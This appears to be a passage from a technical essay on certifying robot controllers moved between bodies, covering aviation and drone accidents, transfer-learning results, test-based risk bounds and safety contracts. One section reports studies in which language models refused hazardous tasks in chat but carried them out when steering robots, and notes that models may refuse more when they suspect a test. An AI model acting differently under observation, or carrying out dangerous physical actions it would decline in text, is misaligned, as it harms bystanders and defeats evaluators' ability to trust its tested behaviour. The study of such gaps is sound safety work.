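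Two computers managed the fuel. Each rated its own health, and the healthier one became the *master*, the only one allowed to send commands. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005) found that a computer could lose its outputs and remain master if the other computer already had a lower rating. According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), this may have happened on the flight. The master would then have been unable to transfer fuel or to report that it wasn't doing so.

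A backup warning should have alerted the crew. A separate unit detected low fuel directly, usually before the main warning would have appeared. But the computers that displayed warnings ignored its signal unless they had registered both fuel computers as failed, which they had not. Every part followed its own rule, and the manufacturers found no defects when they tested the computers afterwards. Rushby, in *Beyond Integration*, uses the incident to question whether following a certification standard is enough to make a system safe.

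The assembled system needed to be tested with its parts partly broken. If each of the two fuel computers can be fully working, degraded, or unable to send commands, there are nine pairs of states, and engineers could try them all on a test rig. With more components, as with the properties of a robot body, there are soon too many combinations to test, so each part also needs a stated behaviour for abnormal cases. The AAIB recommended two such rules: a computer that has detected a failure of its outputs must not be master, and the backup warning must always sound.

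### Two drones and a crane

In a more recent case, the surroundings changed while the machine stayed the same. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) reproduces the US accident investigators' factual account of a collision in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. On 1 October, they scanned at about 6:58 and found no obstacles. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a construction crew raised a mobile crane to about 197 feet.

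At 9:49, an MK30 delivery drone on a route planned at about 200 feet flew into the crane. The operator stopped work to look at the damage, and a second drone hit the crane. Nobody was hurt. The procedure relied on airspace that was clear at seven staying clear until noon, but airspace over a building site can become obstructed in half an hour. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the MK30 is designed to land safely when it meets an unexpected obstacle. The factual account does not explain why neither drone avoided the crane.

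Flight trials with a newly raised crane boom would have tested the drone's own obstacle detection. If builders had been required to report cranes, the first drone might have stayed away, and an automatic alert from the first drone could have stopped the second.

### When each kind of mismatch appears

The cases fall into six types, according to how the mismatch shows:

| Type | Case | Where a test could reveal it | Where it came to light |
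|---|---|---|---|
| Values out of range | Ariane 5 | On the bench, using values from the new machine | First flight |
| Late data | Therac-25 race conditions | On the bench or in first trials, if the delay is regular | Service |
| Missing protection | Therac-25 interlocks | On the bench, if engineers cause faults deliberately | Service |
| Too much authority | 737 MAX | In a simulator or first trials, with a failed sensor | Simulator and test flights, then two crashes |
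| Conflict between components | A340 | On a rig with the whole system, partly broken | Service |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Drones and crane | In trials, but only for surroundings that someone thought of | Service |

A constant delay affects every movement, so the first trials in a new body will usually expose it, as they would with the swaying delivery van. A fault that depends on rare timing is much harder to find. AECL's quality assurance manager cited 2,700 hours of use as testing for the Therac-25 software. A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 hours has a 58% chance of not appearing in 2,700 hours.

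Missing protection is easy to overlook because it makes no difference until something else goes wrong. In December 2024, two MK30 drones cut their own power in the air at an Oregon test range and fell from 217 and 183 feet. The official probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication after a software update. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reports that the previous model had two switches that confirmed contact with the ground, and that at least two of its three sensors had to agree before it registered a landing. Amazon disputes that the switches would have prevented the crashes. If the sources are right, the case resembles that of the Therac-25, except that the problem appeared in trials. Restoring a physical backup may not be enough, because software often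 controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective.

Controllers tend to meet unfamiliar surroundings in service because there are too many to test beforehand. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the vehicles operate and updated their maps (ItsRecalled, *Vehicle, tire & car seat recalls*). In the terms of a conditional certificate, Waymo added an assumption of use after the controller was already on the road. In June, Waymo recalled its fifth-generation system again because the system could enter closed motorway construction zones, according to a further NHTSA letter (2026).

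### Whether the same accidents can happen to learned controllers

Most of these programs are decades old, and people wrote them line by line. The accidents are still relevant to neural networks because training data can omit a condition just as a specification can. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. The software on Ariane 5, for example, followed its specification when it shut down.

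Late data and excessive authority are almost the same problems with an AI controller, because they depend on the machine. A gripper with twice the force can do more damage after the same mistaken command, regardless of how the controller was made. Race conditions can still occur in the ordinary code that passes images and commands to and from the neural network.

Conflicts between components can also occur in AI-controlled robots. If a motor skill in Huh and colleagues' kitchen robot reported success while an object was still on the floor, the language model could make a sensible decision based on a false report, much as the A340's warning computers did.

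A missing hardware limit may be more dangerous with a learned controller. Suppose a policy learns by trial and error on an arm whose motor electronics cap its speed at 0.25 metres per second. A command for 1 metre per second produces the same movement as a command for 0.25, so training does not favour the lower one. On an arm without the cap, the higher command could move the hand four times as fast.

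Ariane's software detected its overflow and reported a failure, but a neural network normally returns an output for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Developers commonly rescale each input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If a walking robot averaged 1.0 metre per second in training, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a longer-legged body moving at 2.0 metres per second gives the network a value of 5. The training data may have contained no such value, yet the network still produces joint commands that look ordinary. An integrator can add an alarm for extreme values, but the alarm won't detect an unfamiliar combination of individually normal ones.

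A controller that keeps sending commands avoids the sudden loss of output that destroyed Ariane 5, but the rest of the machine must be able to detect when those commands become unreliable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), on the automated driving company Avride, describes a system that may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The regulator had opened an investigation citing 21 incidents.

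An AI controller can fail in similar ways, but its faults are harder to fix. Ariane's engineers could read the code, find the unprotected conversion and switch off the alignment function after lift-off. A trained network has no separate piece of code to correct in this way, and retraining may not remove a fault completely. Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a fix needs its own evidence that it works, whatever the technical cause of the fault. Its vehicles had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and the company said that corrective software was in every vehicle by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the remedy a year later, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after that date.

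Learned controllers have an advantage over the program on Ariane 5 because their developers can train them in simulation on thousands of bodies with different weights, delays and motor strengths. This training may give them a tolerance for such differences that nobody wrote into the older software, but only measurements on a particular new robot can show whether the tolerance extends to it.

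## What tests on one body say about another

Several research groups have run a learned policy on a robot that was not in its training data, usually without further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. The most informative experiments change only the robot, so any change in the results must come from the body.

### Replacing only the robot

*One Policy, Many Embodiments* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually well controlled comparison of one policy on two robots. The team, from Xiaomi and the University of Macau, first tested the policy on ALOHA, a simulated two-armed robot that was part of the training data, and it completed about 89% of the tasks. The researchers then put another two-armed robot, ARX, into the same scenes, with the same object layouts, random disturbances and camera positions, and with its hands starting in matching poses. Without retraining,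 the success rate fell to 35.0%, which made failures about six times as common.

Changing the camera can do similar damage. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a single arm, the same policy completed 98.3% of the standard tasks, 92.8% on a variant that alters the robot's state, and only 51.2% on a variant that alters the camera. An integrator who moved the camera to make room for a larger gripper might not think of the camera move as a change to the body.

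Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*, compared five policies on a simulated pick-and-place task. They trained each one to its best performance on a UR5 arm, using 1,000 demonstrations, and then replaced the UR5 with a Fanuc arm. They also moved the robot's base and rotated the coordinate system that defines which way its hand is pointing. One of the five was π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The others differed mainly in how they describe a movement:

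| What the policy predicts | UR5 | Fanuc, no retraining | Fanuc, after 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint movements (π0) | 82% | 0% | 22% |
| Position of the hand relative to the robot's base | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Position of the hand relative to the camera | 72% | 0% | 52% |
| Movement of the hand relative to the hand itself | 98% | 0% | 92% |
| Movement of the hand relative to the camera | 98% | 94% | 98% |

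The last two policies performed equally well on the UR5, but one of them was useless on the Fanuc. No number of extra trials on the UR5 would have revealed this, though an assessor who knew how each policy represents movement could have predicted it. So a supplier's design documents can be better evidence than its test results about whether a policy will transfer to another body.

The 94% is probably too favorable, though. The researchers designed the winning policy to be unaffected by changes of base and coordinates, which were among the changes they tested. They also used only one task with one arm, whereas Xu and colleagues used a suite of two-armed tasks.

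### Describing movement in a shared way

Most transfer methods give all robots a common language for actions, called a *shared action space*. In the winning policy of the Fanuc test, the network looks at the camera image and predicts how the hand should move as seen from the camera. Ordinary geometry then turns this into a target for the particular robot:

target position = current position + R·d

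Here d is the predicted movement in the camera's coordinates, and R is the rotation that converts those coordinates into the robot's own. Suppose the hand has to move 5 cm to the right in the image. That may be 5 cm along the x-axis of one robot's base and 5 cm along the y-axis of another whose base is at a right angle to the first. The network predicts the same d for both robots, and the formula uses each robot's R to convert it. A network that had learned to output "5 cm along x" would send the second robot's hand the wrong way.

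Xu and colleagues use the same idea with two points, the wrist and the centre of the grasp. A human wrist and fingertips also provide these points, so the researchers could add 2,340 hours of hand video to the training data. A second network translates the predicted motion into joint commands, using the camera's position and the arm's *Jacobian*, a matrix that relates small turns of the joints to movements of the hand. The drop to 35.0% suggests that a common description of the movement is not enough if the new arm can't easily carry it out.

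Shared actions also create an assumption of use, which is that R, the camera's recorded orientation, is correct. If someone knocks the camera 10 degrees out of that orientation, a 30 cm movement ends about 5 cm off target unless the policy corrects it on the way. A certificate for such a controller would need to set a limit on calibration error, and the integrator would have to keep checking the calibration after installation.

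Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, use words as the shared action space. They converted recorded robot motions into phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" and trained a vision-language model to predict them, while a smaller module learned to produce the continuous motion. They reasoned that a model pre-trained on text would keep more of its general knowledge if actions looked like text. They tested the policy on three real arms that were not in the training data: a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera, a YAM and a Kinova. Each arm did two tasks, 20 times each. The policy averaged more than 50% success without retraining, about twice as much as the best comparison policy trained on the same data. All the publicly released models they tried scored zero on the new arms, including a version of π0's successor, π0.5, that had done well on the arm it was trained for.

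### Giving the policy a description of its body

A policy can also take the robot's geometry as an input. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy the position, axis and type of every joint, expressed in each camera's coordinates, and the connections between the joints. The policy can then, for example, detect that an object is near the limit of the arm's reach and approach it from the side.

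To teach OmniAct how geometry affects behaviour, the researchers generated a million simulated arms that could reach and grasp objects without hitting themselves. An automatic planner produced about 1.03 million successful demonstrations on roughly 800,000 of them. In 2,000 test episodes with arms and scenes not used in training, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time. π0.5 succeeded 17.8% of the time, but it had trained on far fewer kinds of body, so the gap is weak evidence for the value of the geometric description. A policy with the same training data and cameras as OmniAct but no description of the body is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded 57.9% of the time. The number of training bodies mattered more than the description, since OmniAct's success rate fell by 26.8 percentage points when it trained on an eighth of them.

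GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that ran the kitchen robot, also attempted some of the tasks. It succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct, and reached 54.8% when allowed twice as many steps.

The researchers then tried two real arms, with 20 starting arrangements each and no retraining:

| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same data, no description of the body | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
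| MolmoAct2, in versions trained for each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAP's policy | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

OpenYAM is a light, short arm, and it was tested with a gripper that none of the policies had seen. Its reach was near the bottom of the range in OmniAct's training data, and it was farther from its nearest neighbour in that data than about 99% of the training arms were from theirs. The policy without a description of the body was only five points behind OmniAct across 2,000 simulated arms, but it failed completely on OpenYAM. Even a test on thousands of bodies can therefore be misleading about a body at the edge of their range. LAP's policy scored zero on OpenYAM, even though a YAM was one of the three arms on which Zha and colleagues had reported success.

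A supplier could publish such a measure of distance and certify its controller only for bodies within a stated limit. This would resemble the ν-gap for linear controllers, but no theorem would support it. Each controller would also need its own limit, since OmniAct did almost as well on the distant arm as on the Franka.

The most favourable result for transfer came from the Franka arm. OmniAct had not been trained on that arm, yet it succeeded in 69.1% of 2,622 simulated episodes, compared with 63.0% for MolmoBot, the best of four policies trained for the Franka. On tasks that involved closing things such as drawers, however, OmniAct succeeded 52.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the five policies.

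### Retraining on the new body

If zero-shot transfer fails, an integrator can retrain the policy for its own robot. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA researchers did this for a model that predicts future video and robot actions together. They needed only 55 demonstrations, about half an hour of data, to move it from the AgiBot G1 to a two-armed YAM robot. The retrained model then followed instructions about objects that weren't in those demonstrations, such as pumpkins and teddy bears.

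Experience from one robot can also help another. When the researchers added 20 minutes of YAM video to the training data for the AgiBot's policy, its average progress on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 9.5 points, so part of this gain may be luck. Quick adaptation makes a model easier to fit to a new body, but half an hour of data gives a certifier very little with which to test for rare dangers.

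### Why task success is not safety

All these percentages count completed tasks. As with Reichwein's picking robots, they are of little use for judging harm, because a robot can fail a grasp harmlessly or complete one dangerously. On the OpenYAM arm, Fan and colleagues used a single mark for three other policies to show that they either failed or behaved "completely unsafely" on every attempt. Those two outcomes are equally bad for a benchmark, but a safety assessor would need to know which one occurred.

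The risk of harm in a run depends on how often the robot succeeds and on how dangerous each outcome is:

risk = P(success) × harm rate in successes + P(failure) × harm rate in failures

The same drop in a policy's success rate can raise or lower the risk of harm, depending on how often successes and failures cause harm. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on one body and 35% on another. If harm occurs in 0.1% of successes and 1% of failures, because failed grasps drop objects on people's feet, the risk rises from 0.19% to about 0.69%. If failures are harmless and harm occurs in 0.2% of successes, the risk falls from 0.18% to 0.07%. Both calculations assume that the harm rates for successes and failures stay the same on the new body, which a stronger gripper would make unlikely.

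A more capable policy may also be better at doing dangerous things. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in danger, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The researchers trained four VLAs only on demonstrations of the safe tasks and tested them early and late in training. As the policies became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same problem appeared with π0 on a real Franka arm.

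The benchmark records how far a policy gets in a task as well as whether it finishes. A policy that carries the power bank to the cooktop but fumbles it at the last moment has still attempted the dangerous action. Completion rates alone could therefore make a policy in an unfamiliar body look safe when it is only clumsy. If the integrator then retrains it to improve its grip, it may start completing dangerous tasks again, along with useful ones.

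### Whether rules of conduct carry over from chat

Part of a general-purpose model's safety comes from its training to refuse harmful requests and notice hazards. It would be convenient for suppliers if the model behaved this way in every body. In its technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that its models had answered questions about hazards in text and images well. The company took this as "some initial assurances" that the safety standards of its other models also applied to its robot models.

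Answering questions about hazards turns out to be quite different from acting on the answers. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading language models the same five dangerous tasks and changed only the way the models responded. The tasks included putting a pressurised can on a burner and using a knife on a baby doll. With almost no attempt to trick the models, the shares of refusals were:

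| What the model had to produce | Refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| A program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Hand positions for a simulated robot | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects on the table | 18% |
| Joint angles for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Hand positions for a real robot (612 trials, six models) | 18% |
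| Joint angles for a real robot (252 trials, three models) | 41% |

The models refused most written requests for a robot plan involving the can, but none of them refused when they had to move the simulated robot. They had the same list of objects in both cases, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drop in refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of the trials on the real robot.

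The transcripts show several causes. Sometimes a model failed to recognise an object. In other trials it named the object correctly but overlooked the danger. In 174 runs, models agreed to put the can on the burner without mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raised these dangers in writing. Of the 69 refusals to harm the doll that came before the robot moved, 35 depended on the possibility that it was a real infant. A sharper camera might remove that doubt and the refusal with it, so whether a model refuses may depend partly on the robot's body.

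Conduct sometimes improved on the robot. Both Claude models in the experiment answered every written request about the doll, but on the real robot they and two other models refused 70 of 78 such trials. This is still a problem for a certifier, because chat results predict behaviour on a robot poorly in either direction. The experiment was limited in that each task had only one wording and another language model classified the simulated responses. The researchers also point out that models may refuse more often when they suspect a test, so they could refuse less often in ordinary use.

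Models also have trouble with limits specific to one body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models limits such as a maximum load of 20 kg, showed them pictures, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The best models of the time recognised types of risk in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. Yet the models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of 164 cases, and the top models made the most errors on limits involving the gripper's shape and type. More time to reason and training on examples of such limits both helped.

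Those models are now more than a year old. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, Google DeepMind added a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the release of Gemini Robotics 2. *ARC* also argues that a test of this kind can't settle what a given robot may do at a given site. The older result still shows that an integrator can't count on written instructions alone to make a model respect a new body's limits, unless someone has measured how reliably the model follows them.

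Instructions do have a large effect in some cases. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hold back when an order is harmless but ambiguous or impossible, such as putting a keyboard into a cup. The best model held back on 39.0% of 6,069 orders, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model that plans tasks for robots, on 16.5%. Better prompting raised Gemini's rate to 93.6%. Every order in the test called for restraint, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and this figure alone doesn't show whether the robot would remain useful. But if the wording of a prompt can change the result by 77 percentage points, a certificate has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

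### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the maker of the hospital base completes 3,000 test runs without a dangerous failure. If the probability of such a failure is p per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a dangerous failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.1% per run. At that rate, a base that makes 50 trips a day could still have a dangerous failure every 20 days on average. To show that the risk is below one in a million, the maker would need about three million clean runs. By the same arithmetic, a policy that completed none of 20 tasks on the OpenYAM arm could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

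The bound holds only for runs like the ones in the test. Suppose the maker now sells the same base, with the same controller, to a second hospital. Let P(s) be the share of test runs in which situation s occurred, Q(s) its share in the new hospital, and r(s) the risk in that situation. If no situation is more than M times as common as before, then:

new risk = Σ Q(s)·r(s) ≤ M × Σ P(s)·r(s) = M × old risk

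Suppose 1% of the test runs crossed a wet floor, and 8% of the runs in the new hospital will. If no other situation has become more common by a larger factor, M is 8 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. This is the worst case, in which the base fails only on wet floors. About 30 of the 3,000 test runs crossed one, and 30 clean runs can't rule out a 10% failure rate there. With 8% of runs on wet floors, a 10% failure rate on them would mean 0.8% overall.

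In a 2017 paper, the reliability researchers Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo derived a conservative bound for systems that meet a different mix of situations, or *profile*, in use than in testing. If no test run fails, the bound is approximately three times the largest value of Qᵢ/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of test runs in situation class i and Qᵢ is that class's share of the situations met in use.

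This calculation also shows which tests to add. To bring the bound for the second hospital back to 0.1%, the maker needs 240 runs on wet floors without a failure. It already has 30, so it has to add only 210, and it can reuse the other 2,970 runs as they are. The calculation assumes that wet floors in the two hospitals are equally slippery. If the second hospital polishes its floors, they belong in a separate class.

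If a situation never occurred in testing, its nᵢ is zero and the formula gives no bound. If the new hospital has ramps and nobody has tested the base on one, the 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about how it behaves there. If only 2% of trips use a ramp, ramps can add at most 2 percentage points to the risk, but that is 20 times the original bound. The maker would have to test the base on ramps or keep it off them.

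### Why the bound fails for a new body

Changing the operating environment alters how often each situation occurs, while changing the body also alters what happens next in every situation, because the same command produces a different movement. One can still compare whole runs by dividing the probability of each possible sequence of events in the new body by its probability in the old one. This ratio is the product of the corresponding ratios for each step.

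Suppose the new body is so similar that no movement is ever more than 1.05 times as likely as before. Over a run of 200 steps, the ratio could grow to:

1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

Multiplying the original bound of 0.1% by 17,000 gives 1,700%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. A learned policy's small errors compound similarly over a long task. To keep the multiplier M at 10, and so the bound at 1%, the ratio per step would have to stay below about 1.012.

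Real robots usually differ by much more. If one arm is 10 cm longer than another, the same joint angles put its hand where the shorter arm's hand would practically never have reached from the same starting position. The ratio for that step is enormous or infinite, so the old runs give no bound.

The new body may still be safe. The factor of 17,000 describes the worst case, in which every small difference pushes towards an accident. Feedback normally corrects many of these differences, and OmniAct's results on the two real arms suggest that a policy can perform about equally well in quite different bodies. But an integrator who wants to rely on this needs evidence other than the old test record, such as a proof about the control loop or new trials.

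Testing the controller in the new body often takes fewer runs than relying on tests in the old one. With a factor of 17,000, the supplier would need more than five million clean runs in the old body to support a bound of 1% in the new one. The integrator could support the same bound with 300 clean runs in the new body, perhaps in stages that begin with people kept at a distance.

A supplier could instead sample the bodies. If it drew 3,000 robots at random from all those the certificate covers and ran each one once without a failure, the bound of 0.1% would apply to that population. But the bound would cover only the average risk, and one company's robot could be much more likely to fail. For example, if one robot in 2,000 had a geometry that made the controller fail every time, the average risk would be only 0.05%, and the supplier would still have a 22% chance of seeing no failures in its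 test.

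## Joining separate safety arguments with contracts

If tests on one body prove little about another, the supplier and the integrator could each argue half of the safety case and then join the halves. Rushby examined this idea for aircraft software in *Modular Certification* (2001). In its simplest form, one team certifies a part, another certifies the rest of the aircraft, and someone combines the results. Rushby found that this can't work in general, and used Concorde's tyres as an example.

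The tyres affect the rest of the aircraft in two ways by design: they carry its weight along the runway, and they give off heat after the wheels retract. A tyre maker could write requirements for both and test against them. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and that interaction would not be in any interface document because nobody designed it. The same tyre might pose no such hazard on a different aircraft. The only way to find out is to examine the tyre on the particular aircraft, as certification already does.

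Rushby considered software next because it can't burst. He still judged it "completely unworkable" to certify control software separately from the function it controls. He thought it feasible to certify several programs separately from each other, though only as part of one known aircraft. An assessor would examine that aircraft's engine controller using written assumptions about the software of the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The assessor would then examine the thrust reverser's software using assumptions about the engine controller.

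Taken at face value, his conclusion rules out approving a robot controller before knowing which body it will control. A supplier making the conditional claim could reply that it treats the body as another part with its own written guarantees. This reply works for hazards that arise through quantities the two companies have written down, such as the speed of a hand that hits someone. It fails for a hydraulic hose that bursts because the controller reverses the arm too often, which is the robot equivalent of Concorde's tyre.

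### Guarantees for working and failing parts

Programmers usually verify that parts work together when nothing is broken. Certification also has to cover what each part does when another has failed. For example, the thrust reverser's software may use data from the engine controller, but it should check that the data are intact and recent, and do something safe if they aren't.

This reasoning requires *partitioning*, which means that a failed part can affect other software only through its stated outputs. Suppose a humanoid runs its language model and its balance software on the same computer. If the language model takes up all the processor time, the balance software may miss a deadline and the robot may fall, even though the two programs never exchange a message. A failed program can't be relied on to stay within its limits, so the operating system or the network has to enforce them. Rushby,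 in *Modular Certification Research Activities*, considers the CAN bus, a network common in vehicles and robots, unsuitable for highly critical uses.

Each part then needs a series of guarantees, from normal operation at level 0 down to the least it will do when much has failed. For the hospital base, two of the parts might have these:

| Level | Person detector | Base controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports positions at most 0.1 s old | Drives at up to 1 m/s |
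| 1 | Reports positions at most 0.5 s old | Drives at up to 0.3 m/s |
| 2 | Reports nothing | Brakes and stays where it is |

An assessor has to establish three properties of each part:

- *Safe function*: the part does its own job safely under every combination of faults that its documents allow for, whether inside it or in other parts.
- *True guarantees*: under the same faults, the part always delivers at least one of its listed guarantees.
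- *Controlled failure*: if the part's own faults and the guarantees it receives are all at level i or better, it delivers a guarantee at level i or better.

The A340's fuel system apparently lacked true guarantees, since a computer could stay in charge after losing its outputs.

Controlled failure prevents what Rushby calls a domino effect. Suppose the detector's camera slows down, the controller responds by braking in jerks, and the jerks blur the remaining images until the detector reports nothing. The base has dropped to level 2 because of a fault that belonged at level 1. Software that waits for other software can also spread a failure. If a gripper's program pauses until the controller acknowledges each message, a controller crash also freezes the gripper, perhaps while it is closing on someone's fingers. Rushby therefore advises that no part should control another's progress.

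The bottom row of the table suits a wheeled base, but a humanoid that freezes may fall over. Its balance software therefore has to stay safe with no assumptions about the model that sends it commands. Rushby takes "no assumptions" to allow any behaviour, including commands that look malicious.

### What a contract states

Computer scientists write such guarantees as *contracts*. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what the developer of a part assumes about its surroundings and G is what the part guarantees if A holds. A part M satisfies the contract if:

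(behaviour of M) and A ⇒ G

The arrow means "implies". If A is true of M's surroundings, everything M can do satisfies G. The contract places no restriction on M if A is false.

Suppose the hand of the factory arm may travel at most 10 cm after a sensor reports that a person is too close. The two suppliers offer these contracts:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The hand never moves faster than commanded | At most 0.25 m/s near people; a stop command within 0.08 s of the report |
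| Arm | The load is at most 3 kg | The hand never moves faster than commanded and stands still within 0.15 s of a stop command |

At worst, the hand keeps its full speed until the last moment:

0.25 m/s × (0.08 s + 0.15 s) = 5.75 cm

This is inside the margin, and the integrator has shown it without seeing the controller's training data or the arm's drawings. Another maker's arm needs 0.40 seconds to stop, so its hand could travel 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12 m, or 12 cm, which is outside the margin. The integrator must refuse this combination, although neither product has a defect.

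Lowering the speed limit to 0.20 m/s would reduce the second arm's worst case to 9.6 cm. The arm might also qualify without the lower limit if the contract included more information. If its maker could guarantee that the arm slows down evenly, the hand would travel 2 cm before the stop command and 5 cm after it, 7 cm in total. A supplier that asks for stopping distance as well as stopping time will therefore reject fewer suitable arms. Both calculations cover only the hand's movement. Someone walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s covers 37 cm in the same 0.23 seconds and could still collide with it.

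Contracts also determine when one part may replace another. A part with contract (A′, G′) can take the place of one with contract (A, G) if:

A ⇒ A′, and (A and G′) ⇒ G

The new part's contract must have no stronger assumptions and no weaker guarantees than the old part's. An arm that stops within 0.12 seconds at loads up to 5 kg can replace the arm in the table. One that stops within 0.05 seconds, but only with loads up to 2 kg, can't replace it even though it stops faster. The same test applies to a new release of the controller, which may react sooner but need a camera with twice the frame rate.

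To join parts in a chain, the integrator checks that the guarantees so far imply the next part's assumption. Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*, illustrate this with three small contracts:

- P: if the input is below 20, the output is below twice the input.
- Q: if the input is below 20, the output is below the input plus 15.
- R: the output is the sum of two inputs, with no assumption.

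The task is to show that the system's final output stays below 50 if its input is below 10. Suppose P sends its output to Q and R, Q sends its output to R, and all signals are whole numbers. The input is then at most 9, so P's output is at most 17, which meets Q's assumption. Q's output is then at most 31, and R's final output is at most 48, which is below 50. If the signals could be fractions, an input of 9.9 could produce a final output of almost 54.6, and the proof would fail. The contract therefore needs to specify the number format, as it also needed to on Ariane 5.

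Cofer and colleagues at the avionics company Rockwell Collins used this approach on drug infusion pump software. Analysing the software as a whole took more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties, while analysing it part by part took 4 minutes and 33 seconds. They also found some requirements that couldn't be divided among the parts and others that no program could meet. A robot contract could easily be impossible to meet too, for example if it guaranteed a distance of one metre from everyone in a corridor 1.5 metres wide.

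A controller and its body depend on each other, so their safety arguments form a loop with no starting point, unlike a chain. The arm's sensors may be accurate only while the hand moves slowly, and the controller may keep the hand slow only while the sensors are accurate. Circular arguments like this can be unsound. Suppose one arm guarantees to release a tray if the other eventually grips it, and the other guarantees to grip the tray if the first eventually releases it. If neither arm acts, both satisfy their contracts, but the handover never happens.

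A sound argument can put the steps in order of time. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two guarantees:

1. Both hold at step 0.
2. If G₂ has held up to step t, G₁ holds at step t + 1.
3. If G₁ has held up to step t, G₂ holds at step t + 1.

Both guarantees then hold at every step, because neither can be the first to fail. The slow hand and the accurate sensors fit this pattern if the arm starts at rest. The arms with the tray don't, because "eventually" doesn't refer to a particular step. Rushby recommends computer scientist Kenneth McMillan's rule for circular reasoning and checked its soundness with theorem-proving software.

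### When two controllers move the same body

Two programs that control the same machine can endanger each other even if they don't share a computer or exchange data. Rushby's research slides give the example of an engine controller and a thrust reverser. The reverser's doors must not move while the engine's thrust is above idle, whatever messages the two programs send. Partitioning doesn't prevent this hazard because it protects only computers and communications.

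Suppose the maker of the hospital base adds an arm from another company. The base starts to tip forwards if it brakes harder than:

a = g × d / h

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With the arm folded, d is 0.25 metres and h is 0.5 metres, so the limit is 4.9 m/s². The base's controller guarantees never to brake harder than 3 m/s². The machine weighs 80 kg, including 12 kg for the arm and its load. When the arm moves this 12 kg forward by 0.8 metres, the centre of mass moves forward by 0.12 metres, which reduces d to 0.13 metres and the limit to about 2.6 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² can then tip the machine over even though both controllers satisfy their contracts.

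Rushby sees no way to avoid analyzing the whole machine here. The results become new requirements for the individual controllers. The base might have to brake more gently while the arm is extended, which lengthens its stopping distance, or the arm might have to stay folded while the base moves. Only the integrator can discover these requirements, since neither supplier knew about the other's product.

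### Conditional safety certificates

The conditions in a contract need checking each time a machine changes. Schneider and Trapp proposed *conditional safety certificates*, which let the machines do this themselves. An independent body examines the safety argument in advance and approves several guarantees, each with a logical rule for which conditions must be true for it to hold. Some conditions are guarantees from other machines, and others are facts a machine can check on the spot, such as the temperature.

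Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, apply the method to a baler that takes control of another company's tractor. The baler steers the tractor along rows of cut crop and stops it when a bale is complete. One hazard is that the tractor might start moving by itself while someone stands nearby. Farm machinery has its own scale of safety levels, on which this hazard needs level d near houses but only level c where bystanders are rarer. The baler can therefore offer three guarantees:

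| Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Full automation | Tractor meets level d |
| Full automation in certain areas | Tractor meets level c, and position and map data show few bystanders |
| No automatic steering and no starting from standstill | None |

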